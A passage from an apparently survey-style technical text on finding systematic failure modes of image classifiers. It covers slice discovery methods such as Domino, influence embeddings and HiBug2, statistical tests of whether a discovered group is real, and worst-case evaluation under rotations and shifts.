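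Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, but an engineer who relied on it would still have missed most of them. Some misses may be less serious than they look, since a trained network can have other weak slices that nobody planted, and Domino may have returned one of those. On photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among the thousands of phrases in 35% of the cases with rare slices, 41% of those with correlations and 39% of those with wrong labels, which is good for a list that long.

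On photographs with rare or mislabelled slices, about 64% of the ten images that Domino ranked highest in its best-matching group belonged to the planted slice, roughly twice the share for the next-best method. This measure, precision at 10, is the usual one in the field. On correlation slices, which make up 520 of the 984 photograph cases, a much simpler method that groups images by recorded and predicted label did better. The example of the ten photographs shows why this can work. If the correlation is strong enough, the cows that the model labelled "horse" are already the group of cows on beaches, and clustering can add only a name for that group.

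The joint embeddings helped less than the design suggests, though text is still needed for the captions. CLIP's embeddings beat those of BiT, a network trained on images without text, by 9 points with simulated classifiers, but there was no difference with real trained networks. Both did nearly 15 points better than the embeddings inside the network under test, which earlier methods had often used. A network that cannot recognise a feature probably doesn't arrange its embeddings by that feature either.

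In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) applied Domino's mixture model to embeddings of chest X-rays, the radiologist's reports and the technical record of each scan. They concatenated the three embeddings with equal weight and tested the method on networks with planted failures.

| Embedding | Correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
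| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and record | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Record only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Image, report and record | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| No grouping | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

The figures are average precision at 10, except in the last row, which gives the share of all misclassified images that have the planted attribute. Adding the record to the image helped in every case, but using all three sources was never best. The record alone reached 0.909 on the rare group because that group consisted of side views, and the record includes the view. So the extra sources help most when the cause is already written in one of them. With wrong labels, several embeddings did worse than no grouping, and more than half of the runs that used only the record produced no valid group.

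Liu and colleagues also replaced Domino's captions with a count of words. They looked for words that were more typical of the text attached to misread X-rays than of the text for correctly read X-rays of the same class. For the wrong labels planted on frontal views, the word that stood out was "portable". Portable X-rays are frontal in practice, but a reader needs medical knowledge to make that connection.

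### One failure direction for each class

Jain and colleagues' *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* replaces the mixture model with a linear classifier. For each class, they take the embeddings of images that the original model labelled correctly and of those it got wrong, and they train the linear classifier to separate the two. It computes

$$w \cdot z + b,$$

where $z$ is the image's embedding, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. A positive result predicts an error. The weights define a direction in the embedding space along which errors become more likely, and because phrases lie in the same space, the phrases furthest along that direction can serve as captions.

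Among the six cows, $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -1/2$ separate the errors perfectly. Each cow on a beach scores 1/2 and each cow in a field scores −1/2, so the direction corresponds to "beach". The horses are less informative because the model gets only photograph 10 wrong. The direction that singles it out would point away from beaches and towards night. That could be a real weakness or an accident of one photograph, and the linear classifier cannot distinguish between the two.

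A direction ranks every image in the class, including new, unlabeled ones, so an engineer can look at both ends of the ranking to see what changes. But each class has only one direction. If the classifier also failed on cows in snow, that direction would have to point partly to beaches and partly to snow, and its caption might describe neither. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, do not count the method as slice discovery because it ranks images along a single failure mode and can't return several groups.

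### Grouping errors by their cause in training

Wang and colleagues also changed the criterion for grouping errors. They require that the predictions in a group be "wrong for the same reason", and they look for that reason in the training data. The images no longer have to share something a person can understand.

Their starting point is the influence function, which estimates how much the loss on a test image $z$ would change if one removed a training image $z'$ and trained the network again. The estimate is

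$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z')^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ describes how the loss on $z$ responds to small changes in the network's internal numbers, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around their final values. A positive result means that the training image helped with the test image, and a negative result means that it did harm.

On ImageNet, computing this for every training image would give each test image a list of over a million numbers. Wang and colleagues compress the list to an influence embedding, usually of 100 numbers, built so that multiplying the embeddings of a training image and a test image approximates the influence. They then group the test images with K-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres. Two test images end up in the same group if the same training images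 helped or harmed the model's predictions on them.

A simplified case shows why errors of one kind tend to gather. If one considers only the last layer of the network and leaves out $H$, the similarity of two images is

$$(y-p)^{\mathsf T}(y'-p') \times x^{\mathsf T}x',$$

where $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, $p$ holds the network's probabilities, and $x$ is the network's own representation of the image. Suppose that the cow-and-horse classifier always gives its answer 90%. For photographs 4 and 5, $y-p$ is (0.9, −0.9), so the first factor is 1.62. Between photograph 4 and the misclassified horse in photograph 10 it is −1.62, which pushes the two apart. Between photograph 4 and the correctly labelled cow in photograph 1 it is only 0.18. The formula thus groups errors by type without a setting like Domino's γ.

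After finding a group, Wang and colleagues list its opponents, the training images that most worsened the network's predictions for that group. For the beach cows, these would probably be horses on beaches. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a network that identifies a patient's stage of growth from hand X-rays. In three separate runs, they added a tag, a stripe or blur to all the training images from one stage and left the test images unchanged. Each time, the method found the test images from that stage that the network now misclassified, and about 80% of the opponents had the added alteration.

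On ImageNet, the researchers examined a ResNet-18 with 69% accuracy and searched for groups of at least 25 images on which its accuracy was at most 40%. They found 25 groups, containing 954 images. One consisted mostly of sidewinders, a kind of snake, which the network often misclassified as horned vipers. Another combined vine snakes with analogue clocks. That group's strongest opponents were training images with clock hands, which look rather like thin snakes. This explanation is the researchers' interpretation, since the method only lists the opponents. If it is right, images misclassified for the same reason can look quite different to a person, and a method that groups images by visual similarity would separate them.

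Wang and colleagues' method, influence embeddings, beat Domino in eight of nine comparisons on the planted failures that Eyuboglu and colleagues had published. For rare slices in photographs, its precision at 10 was 0.65, compared with 0.40 for Domino. In another test on simple synthetic images, it found 91% of the planted weaknesses and Domino found 64%, but 15% of its reported findings were false, compared with 7% of Domino's. It also needs the training data and the network's internals, while Domino needs only the network's outputs. An engineer who rents a model from another company could therefore use Domino but not influence embeddings.

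### Clustering the concepts that a model gets wrong

Captions from CLIP describe the features CLIP detects in a group of images, which may have nothing to do with why another network failed on them. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) avoids this problem by working with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of named concepts, such as "webbed feet" or "lake in the background", and then compute the label from those predictions alone.

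This design lets them change one concept and see whether the label changes. They use such changes to find which concepts most affect the misclassified images of each class. Then they cluster the misclassified images by the network's scores for those concepts. To explain a cluster, they look for the concepts whose change would most alter which images fall into it.

One of the groups contains land birds that the network labelled as water birds. The group's explanation was size. The network had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the birds recorded as medium-sized are water birds. Most of the birds in the group were also in front of water, but the background alone does not seem to explain the errors, because the network correctly labelled about 80% of all land birds on water. In other groups, the network predicted every important concept correctly and still gave the wrong label,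 which typically happens when the combination of concepts is rare in training. The first kind of error calls for better recognition of a concept, and the second for more training examples of the combination.

On four datasets with known weaknesses, Konforti and colleagues' method scored higher than Domino and HiBug2, a 2025 method that tags images before grouping them. For a jointly trained network on the bird images, its precision at 10 was 0.83, against 0.62 for Domino. The gap was much larger for whole groups, with an average of 76% of the images in its matched groups belonging to the planted slice, compared with 24% for Domino. The researchers attribute part of the advantage to clustering only the errors. This makes the groups purer, but the engineer must then return to the correctly labelled images to learn how often the suspected cause leads to an error, as the 80% figure for land birds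 shows.

The main drawback is that someone has to supply the concepts. The bird dataset came with annotations for 112 concepts describing parts of birds, but few datasets have such annotations. An engineer with an ordinary network would also have to train a concept bottleneck model, and the results would describe that model's errors rather than the original network's.

### Tagging first and enumerating groups

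*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) tags every image before forming groups, instead of grouping first and describing the groups afterwards. Each group therefore comes with a description, which fits all its members if the tags are right. The researchers object that clustering in CLIP's space often mixes several properties, and they cite nonsensical captions from earlier tests, such as "a photo of setup by banana".

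The program uses OpenAI's GPT models to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. It shows GPT pairs of images from the dataset and asks how they differ, and asks which attributes might make two classes harder to tell apart. It then creates a fixed list of tags for each attribute and assigns every image one tag from each list.

The next step is to list all combinations of tags and measure the classifier's accuracy on each. With 20 attributes of four tags each, there are 72,960 combinations of three tags and over 1.2 million of four. Chen and colleagues reduce the work by starting with single tags and adding one at a time. Adding a tag can never increase the number of matching images, so once a combination has fewer than ten, the program drops it and every larger combination that contains it. For combinations of four attributes, their search was about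 510 times faster than checking every combination.

Suppose that the attributes for the ten photographs are animal, place and light, and that a group needs at least two images. The engineer flags groups with an accuracy of 40% or less, which is at least 20 points below the overall 60%. Among the single tags, only "beach" qualifies, at 40%. Among the pairs, "cow, beach" qualifies at 0% and "beach, day" at 33%. Among the triples, "cow, beach, day" qualifies at 0%. The program cannot use accuracy to decide when to stop adding tags, because tags with high accuracy can have low accuracy in combination. For example, "horse" has 75% and "field" 80%, but "horse, field" has only 50%.

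Clustering and tagging both find the failure on beach cows. Clustering gives one group with a one-word caption, which could have been wrong. Tagging gives four exact but overlapping descriptions, and the engineer has to notice that "cow, beach" explains the others. Tagging also depends on the list of attributes. If the list had left out place, no group would have fallen below 50% and the failure would have stayed hidden. Clustering can find the failure without anyone listing the attribute in advance, but only if the embedding separates beaches from fields.

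The overlap is much greater in practice. On five ImageNet classes of bears, including teddy bears, Chen and colleagues found 1,086 weak combinations of three tags for a ResNet-18 and 499 for CLIP. One of the ResNet-18's combinations suggests that it confuses white teddy bears that aren't holding anything with polar bears. Many combinations describe nearly the same images, so the counts aren't numbers of separate failure modes. Some will also be due to chance. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, its accuracy on a random group of ten images has about a 5% chance of being more than 20 points lower. Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags hardly change a group's average. This is true of large groups, but in a group of ten, each wrongly included image can shift the accuracy by up to ten points.

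The better evidence for the method is that its groups help repair a model. Chen and colleagues chose about 500 extra training images that matched the ResNet-18's weakest combinations, and its accuracy on separate test images rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. The same number of randomly chosen images raised accuracy to 81.7%, so the choice of images accounts for about two of the six percentage points gained.

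Tags can also help find failures slightly outside the dataset. Chen and colleagues took tag combinations on which the classifier did poorly, replaced one tag with its nearest neighbour in CLIP's space, and tested the classifier on images that fit the new description. Its performance on these images was 7.6% lower than overall. When they had GPT suggest difficult combinations without any knowledge of the classifier's errors, the drop was 18.4%. This suggests that general knowledge of what is hard to recognise can be more useful than small variations on known errors.

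### Writing the failure mode as a sentence

Some failure modes cannot be fully described with simple tags. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" omit that a person is blocking the view of the bicycle, and no simple tag covers a dumpster that looks like a truck. Such cases matter most in object detection, where a model has to find and outline each object in a picture and can be right about some objects and wrong about others.

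*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes each suspected failure mode in a sentence and then tests it. A language model proposes some of the sentences from a description of the task, and others come from patterns in captions of the dataset's images. A vision-language model is then asked whether the sentence fits each object, and its relative probabilities for "yes" and "no" give a score between 0 and 1. If the sentence describes a real weakness, objects with higher scores should have more errors, so the method keeps a sentence if errors rise steeply enough with the score.

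Their trend test is more lenient than it sounds. They fit a line within each of many small windows of similar scores and keep the steepest slope, so one steep window is enough to pass even if errors do not rise elsewhere. A stricter test based on rank correlation gave nearly the same results, so the leniency is less of a concern. The trend test still rejected some plausible ideas, such as "very distant cars", for which errors did not rise consistently.

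To evaluate the method of Zhang and colleagues, three researchers defined 42 failure modes in the errors of several models, half for detection and half for outlining objects pixel by pixel. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching objects to these failure modes. On the detection half, the method reached a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It produced 102 sentences, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags. A language model judged 74% of the sentences relevant to a known failure mode, compared with 36% of the combinations.

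They made this test easier than real use in one respect. For every object outside the defined failure modes, they replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers, so no scattered errors were left to mislead a method. The sentences that the language model wrote from the task description scored 0.62 by themselves, while those drawn from the dataset scored 0.21. The method therefore seems better at confirming difficulties that an expert could have guessed than at discovering a dataset's peculiarities. Confirming them can still be useful. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector with more weight on bicycles partly hidden by people, its score for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on the bicycle images raised it only to 28.6.

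They also compared methods on image classification. On the bird images, they report a precision at 10 of 0.90 for Jain and colleagues' failure directions and 1.00 for Domino. Konforti and colleagues measured between 0.53 and 0.72 for Domino on the same dataset, depending on the network. The classifiers, the choice of the number of groups and other settings can differ between tests, so a score from one paper is weak evidence of how a method would rank in another.

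## Testing whether a discovered group is real

Precision at 10 compares a group with a known failure mode, but engineers who test their own classifier have no list of known failure modes. A slice discovery method gives them a few dozen groups of photographs, and they have to decide which of them justify collecting more data. To decide, they can check whether the classifier's error rate on the group is high, whether the images share one property that a person can describe, and whether the classifier also fails on new images with that property.

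The engineers can check a group's error rate and shared property by looking at the group itself, but they need new images to test whether the failure extends beyond it. A high error rate alone is weak evidence that the group is real. As Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, a random sample of misclassified images also has a high error rate, and its members may have nothing else in common.

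### When a group misrepresents its description

To extend an example from Plumb and colleagues, suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If the test set has 200 such photographs, the classifier mislabels about 20, and a method that looks for errors can return exactly those images. The group's error rate is 100%, and the description "zebras with people" fits every image in it. An engineer could easily conclude that the classifier can't handle zebras with people, even though it labels 90% of them correctly.

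The completeness problem arises when a group contains only some of the images that fit its description, and the method chose them because the classifier got them wrong. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a likely result of designing methods to return groups with many errors, since such a method can raise a group's error rate by leaving out images the classifier got right. Domino's exponent γ probably contributes, because a high value separates images the classifier got wrong from similar images it got right.

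A description can also be too narrow. If the classifier fails on all zebras, an engineer given the description "zebras with people" will collect photographs that cover only part of the problem.

### What people concluded from the groups

Johnson and colleagues measured how often people draw correct conclusions from such groups. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect which objects appear in a photograph, using COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They planted no errors, so any failure modes were natural, and they set aside 75% of the photographs as a test set so the methods had plenty of images to search.

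They chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. An error was a photograph in which the network missed the object. For each kind, they took the top four groups from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four groups of randomly chosen errors. PlaneSpot, a method by Plumb and colleagues, clusters images using the network's own representation, reduced to two numbers per image. The baseline represents an engineer looking through errors in no particular order.

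Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning or computer vision each described 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. The students first saw 40 random photographs of the object and the network's overall accuracy. They then saw the top 20 images of a group, with red borders around the errors, and described one kind of image on which they thought the network did badly. They also marked which of the 20 images matched their description. Three students described each of the 60 groups, for 180 descriptions in total.

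To check a description, the researchers used CLIP to rank the test photographs of that object by similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched it, without knowing which method had produced the description or how well the network had done. They then compared the network's accuracy on these photographs with its accuracy on the 100 that CLIP ranked closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching photographs. The researchers left out 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs.

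Of the remaining 136 descriptions, 70 (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Students who saw random errors may have described some correctly because certain difficulties, such as a partly hidden object, are easy to guess.

The groups from the two methods looked more meaningful than the random errors. The students found them easier to describe, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images on average, compared with 9 for the random errors. But descriptions that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two methods. So a group's apparent coherence is not evidence that the model fails on all similar images.

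The students often described the same group differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions.

The percentages also depend on how the researchers chose the photographs to check. The network found the broccoli in 88% of the photographs that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs, probably because CLIP favours clear views. The main check therefore compares two samples that CLIP picked. Johnson and colleagues also tried comparing the photographs matching the description with all photographs of the object. In a variant of this comparison, CLIP picked photographs that fitted the description better than they fitted the plain phrase.

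| Source of the group | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photographs | Correct, alternative CLIP ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino comes first in every column, so the ranking seems reliable, but the overall share of correct descriptions varies from 37% to 68%. All the checks also used the test set that the methods had searched, so the matching photographs could include the errors that had suggested the description. Fewer descriptions might have been correct on new photographs.

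### Gathering everything that fits

A more thorough check uses every image that fits the description, whether or not the model got it right. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) built a program for this, SemSlicer, in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*. They designed and tested it for text, but the approach does not depend on the kind of data.

Suppose an engineer suspects that a toxicity detector wrongly flags comments about Muslims. Searching for "muslim" or "islam" would miss a comment that mentions only Saudi Arabia. SemSlicer turns the keyword into a question ("Is the text related to muslim?") and can add eight sample texts with answers from GPT-4. It then uses a smaller language model to answer the question for every text in the dataset, and the texts with the answer "yes" form the slice. Because this selection doesn't depend on the detector's errors, the slice also includes comments the detector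 classified correctly.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on four datasets with 26 slices whose members were already known, mostly from human annotations, product categories or the way the texts had been written. They scored its selections with F1, which is high only if most of the selected texts belong to the slice and most of the slice's texts are selected. The average F1 was 71.6% for the best automatic version and 75.9% when a person helped write the question. For 6,000 comments, the automatic version cost about $1.70 per slice, while the researchers estimated paid annotators would cost $432.

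On seven of the 26 known slices, the model under test did significantly worse than on the dataset as a whole. SemSlicer's versions of the 26 slices revealed all seven weaknesses, with one false alarm, but were less reliable for measuring how large a weakness was. On comments that human annotators had linked to homosexuality, the toxicity program's accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 93.5% overall. On SemSlicer's version of that slice it was 87.8%, which makes the gap look about half as large. Some of the disagreement may come from annotator errors, though. Yang and colleagues looked at 40 comments that SemSlicer seemed to have put in the wrong slice and judged that 24 of them did belong there.

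Two of the image methods, HiBug2 and the one by Zhang and colleagues, also cover the model's successes, so the completeness problem should affect them less if their tags and answers are right.

### How many groups look bad by luck

Even a complete group can have a high error rate by chance. Suppose that a classifier gets 10% of images wrong and someone forms groups of 20 images at random. A group will have two errors on average. The probability that it has six or more, at least three times the usual rate, is

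$$P(X \ge 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.011.$$

If a model misclassifies 10% of images, a random group of 20 has a 1.1% chance of containing at least six errors. Among 200 such groups, about two will reach six errors by luck. Those groups have no real weakness, so each should have about two errors in its next 20 images. A 30% error rate is much less likely to arise by luck in a larger group. In a random group of 100 images, the probability of at least 30 errors is less than one in ten million.

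This calculation assumes that nobody looked at the errors when forming the groups, but slice discovery methods do look at them. The number of groups the method considered then matters, and it can be far larger than the number it reports. HiBug2, for example, may have to consider 72,960 combinations of three tags. If each combination matched 20 images and had nothing to do with the errors, about 820 of them would still contain six errors or more, so even the ten worst groups would be due to chance.

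It is harder to count the groups that a clustering method considered, because the method can draw boundaries anywhere. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* that such clusters can overfit to a few misclassified examples, especially when the test set is small or the model gets nearly all of it right.

A standard statistical correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses to flag groups of people for whom a model works worse. For each of $m$ groups, one calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if the group were no worse than average. One then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

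$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q,$$

and flags the first $k$ groups. Under the procedure's assumptions, at most a share $q$ of the flags will be false on average. With 200 groups and $q$ at 10%, a group with eight errors in 20 qualifies by itself, since its p-value of 0.0004 is below the limit of 0.0005. Groups with six errors qualify only if at least 23 groups did that badly, because luck alone would produce about two of the 23. Zhang and colleagues report that the rank-correlation version of their trend test gave stable results under this correction.

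The procedure works for groups that someone fixed before looking at the errors. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds on a model's performance that hold for all groups in a collection at once, even an infinite one, so an engineer can search the collection for the worst group and still trust its bound. However, the bounds are loose for small groups, and the engineer must be able to define the whole collection. That is possible for combinations of tags, but much harder for all the clusters that Domino might have formed.

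### Fresh data and what it costs

A simpler remedy is to write down the description and then test it on images not used in the search. An engineer can split the dataset in half before starting, or collect new images afterwards. If two of 200 groups reached six errors by luck, the chance that either will do so again in 20 new images is about 2%.

However, twenty images are too few to confirm a real failure mode reliably. If the classifier's true error rate on the described images is 30%, a sample of 20 will contain six or more errors only 58% of the time. With 50 images and a threshold of 11 errors, the test detects such a failure mode 92% of the time, and the risk of a false alarm stays at about 1%. But if only one photograph in 500 fits the description, finding 50 means going through about 25,000. Splitting the dataset also leaves only half the images for the search, so the smaller failure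 modes may no longer stand out.

Gao and colleagues find new images in LAION-5B, a dataset of 5 billion images paired with text. In their program, AdaVision, a user types a description, CLIP retrieves matching images, and the user marks where the model went wrong. Users discovered that a large vision transformer tends to answer "microwave" for kitchen countertops with no microwave on them. The groups that users found had failure rates two to three times as high as those of the groups Domino found. But AdaVision steers each new round of retrieval towards earlier failures, so the images it collects are not a fair sample of those that match the description. To measure the failure rate accurately, the user needs a final round of images retrieved using only the description.

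### Planting failures to measure what a method misses

Fresh images can test the groups a method returns but can't reveal the failure modes it misses. To measure those misses, researchers plant failure modes and check whether the method finds them, as Eyuboglu and colleagues did for Domino. Other researchers now test new methods on the Domino benchmark. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), for example, uses 886 public test cases from it.

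When a model has weaknesses that researchers didn't plant, it is hard to tell whether an unexpected group is a false finding. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem with SpotCheck, a program that generates simple pictures of shapes. They trained networks to detect whether a picture contains a square, and mislabeled the training pictures in certain groups, such as those with both a square and a circle. Because they controlled every feature of the pictures, they could verify that each network had exactly the failure modes they had planted.

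They then planted failure modes in networks trained on COCO photographs, for example by mislabelling photographs that contained both elephants and people. They tested four methods, including the earlier Spotlight and Barlow, on both kinds of image.

| Method | Planted failure modes found, shapes | Planted failure modes found, photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
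| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

All four methods did far worse on photographs than on shapes, although the criteria for photographs were more lenient. With shapes, a method had to cover at least 80% of a failure mode, using groups in which at least 80% of the images belonged to that failure mode. With photographs, both thresholds were 50%. The methods also found a smaller share of the failure modes when a network had two or three instead of one, so benchmarks that plant only one per network probably make the methods look better than they are.

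Planted failure modes may be easier to find than natural ones. The networks trained on shapes misclassified nearly every image in the planted groups but were 99% accurate on the rest, and few natural failure modes are likely to be that clear-cut. Researchers can also only plant failure modes based on properties they have labels for, and these tend to be simple. Plumb and colleagues do not settle whether failure modes created with wrong labels differ from natural ones.

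Results from Zhang and colleagues partly support this worry. FACTS, an earlier clustering method, had a precision at 10 of 1.00 on bird images with a planted correlation between bird and background, but only 0.28 on expert-defined failure modes in object detection. Part of the drop must come from adapting FACTS to a task it was not designed for. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which was designed for that task, dropped from 1.00 to 0.73. However, their method scored only 0.64 to 0.69 on another dataset with planted correlations, so planted failures are not always easier to find.

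The choice of test can change which method looks better. PlaneSpot found more planted failure modes than Domino in both images of shapes and photographs, but the students in Johnson and colleagues' study wrote more correct descriptions from Domino's groups. The two experiments measured different things, and the difference in the students' results narrowly missed statistical significance. Still, an engineer who relied on the test with planted failures would have chosen PlaneSpot, whose groups led people to wrong conclusions about half the time.

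## Searching over rotations, shifts and colour changes

An engineer who suspects that a classifier fails on tilted photographs can tilt the ones in the test set, which already have labels. Each photograph then provides as many examples as the engineer wants, whereas finding new photographs with a rare property can mean going through tens of thousands. But the resulting images are altered photographs, and the search covers only the kinds of change someone chose to include.

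A perturbation family is a set of image changes defined by an operation $T(x;\phi)$, which turns a photograph $x$ into a changed version, and a set $\Phi$ of allowed settings for $\phi$. For a rotation, $\phi$ is an angle, and $\Phi$ might run from −30 to 30 degrees. $\Phi$ normally includes a setting that leaves the photograph unchanged.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

There are two ways to score a classifier $h$ on a perturbation family. Average accuracy is the share of correct labels when the setting is random:

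$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_{\phi}\big(h(T(x_i;\phi)) = y_i\big).$$

Worst-case accuracy counts a photograph as correct only if the classifier is right at every setting:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\phi\in\Phi} \mathbf{1}\big[h(T(x_i;\phi)) = y_i\big],$$

where the term after the minimum is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. Suppose someone tests a classifier on five photographs at five angles each. If it gets each photograph wrong at one angle, it labels 20 of the 25 images correctly, so its average accuracy is 80%, but its worst-case accuracy is 0% because it fails on every photograph at some angle. If it instead gets one photograph wrong at all five angles and the others right at every angle, both figures are 80%.

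Average accuracy is the better guide for somebody who takes one slightly crooked picture of a plant to find out its name. Worst-case accuracy matters if an attacker can choose the angle, or if a camera films the same object from many angles and a single wrong label can do harm. It is also harder to measure, because a search in practice covers only some of the settings and so can overestimate worst-case accuracy but never underestimate it.

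### Five results for one network

In the family that Engstrom and colleagues studied, a pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre of the photograph, moves to $(u', v')$, where

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u,\qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

The sine and cosine terms rotate the picture by θ, and the last term in each equation shifts it. The new position usually falls between pixels, so the program blends neighbouring values. This blending also makes the image change smoothly with the three parameters, which allows a gradient search.

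The ImageNet photographs were 299 pixels wide, and the shifts went up to 24 pixels each way. The grid had 775 settings, spaced 12 pixels and 2 degrees apart. The gradient search started at a random setting and took 200 steps, each 1% of a parameter's range. The random search, called worst-of-k, tried k random settings and kept the worst. The results are for a standard ResNet-50.

| Settings tried for each photograph | Accuracy |
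| --- | --- |
| None (unmodified) | 76.0% |
| One at random | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 at random | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 31.4% |

The accuracy for one random setting estimates the average accuracy. It is 12.6 points below the accuracy on unmodified photographs. This drop is larger than the 10-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues used for slices, so "tilted and off-centre" is a failure mode of this network. Random shifts alone lower accuracy by less than 3 points, and random rotations alone lower it by about 8.

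The 31.4% means that, for almost 59% of the photographs the network originally got right, at least one small rotation and shift makes it wrong. The rotation and shift that cause the error vary from one photograph to the next, so 31.4% is not the network's accuracy on any kind of photograph that a person could describe.

For most photographs, only a few of the 775 settings cause an error, though for a significant fraction a fifth or more of them do. This explains why ten random draws find many failures and still miss many. If a share $p$ of the settings causes an error on a photograph, the chance that $k$ random draws include at least one of them is

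$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Ten random draws have an 89% chance of including at least one bad setting when a fifth of the settings are bad, and a 40% chance when a twentieth are. When only one of the 775 settings is bad, the chance is about 1.3%.

A grid can also miss errors that fall between its points. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) checked this in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* with a finer grid of 7,500 settings, and found accuracies only slightly lower than with the coarser grid. They tested on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on pictures of house numbers. ImageNet photographs contain much more detail, so the coarser grid may miss more errors on them.

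### Why the gradient search fails

The loss for a single photograph is like a hilly landscape in which each position is a setting and the height is the loss. A gradient search moves uphill from its starting point and stops at the first peak. Engstrom and colleagues plotted this landscape for a few photographs and found many peaks, a lot of them low. A search that ends on a low peak has found a setting with a higher loss than its neighbours, but the network may still give the right label there.

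The angles that cause errors are also scattered. A network may be right at one angle, wrong at a slightly larger one and right again after that, rather than failing at every angle beyond a certain point. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the landscapes had fewer low peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction.

Gradient searches work well for the more familiar attacks that change each pixel slightly. Earlier researchers found that the local maxima of the loss for those attacks have similar values, so it hardly matters which one the search reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that gradient searches work less well for rotations and shifts partly because there are so few parameters. That seems plausible, since a search that can vary thousands of pixels has many more ways to keep increasing the loss than one that can vary only an angle and two shift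 distances.

Avoiding gradients isn't enough by itself, though. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) tried an evolution strategy, a zeroth-order search that also moves step by step. It draws each new setting from a bell curve centred on the worst one found so far. If the new setting is worse for the network, the search moves there and widens the curve. Otherwise, it narrows the curve.

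On an ordinary network for MNIST digits, this search reduced accuracy to 37.6% with ten tries and did no better with 100. Ten independent random draws reduced it to 27.2%, and the grid reduced it to 0%. Barbany Mayor suggests that the worst settings usually lie near the limits of the allowed range, while draws from the bell curve cluster near its centre. The grid and the random draws probably do better because they cover the whole range, whereas the evolution strategy, which also uses no gradients, stays close to settings it has already tried.

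### The cost of more parameters

A grid with $m$ values for each of $d$ parameters has $m^d$ settings. Three parameters are manageable, although running the 775 settings on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images already takes almost 39 million classifications. Barbany Mayor extended the family to six parameters by adding a slant and separate scaling along each axis. Trying five values for each of the three new parameters would multiply the work by 125, to 96,875 versions of every photograph and nearly 5 billion classifications.

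Testing a fixed number of random draws takes the same compute however many parameters there are, but the draws cover less of the space as parameters are added. Barbany Mayor trained an MNIST network to withstand changes in all six parameters. It scored 75.9% against the worst of ten draws and 39.6% against the worst of 100. Its score against the true worst case may be far lower still.

When a family of image changes has many parameters, a search that finds no errors is weak evidence that there are none, because it has probably examined only a small part of the possible images. Any errors it does find are still valid, and the engineer can inspect them.

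### Lost edges and changed meanings

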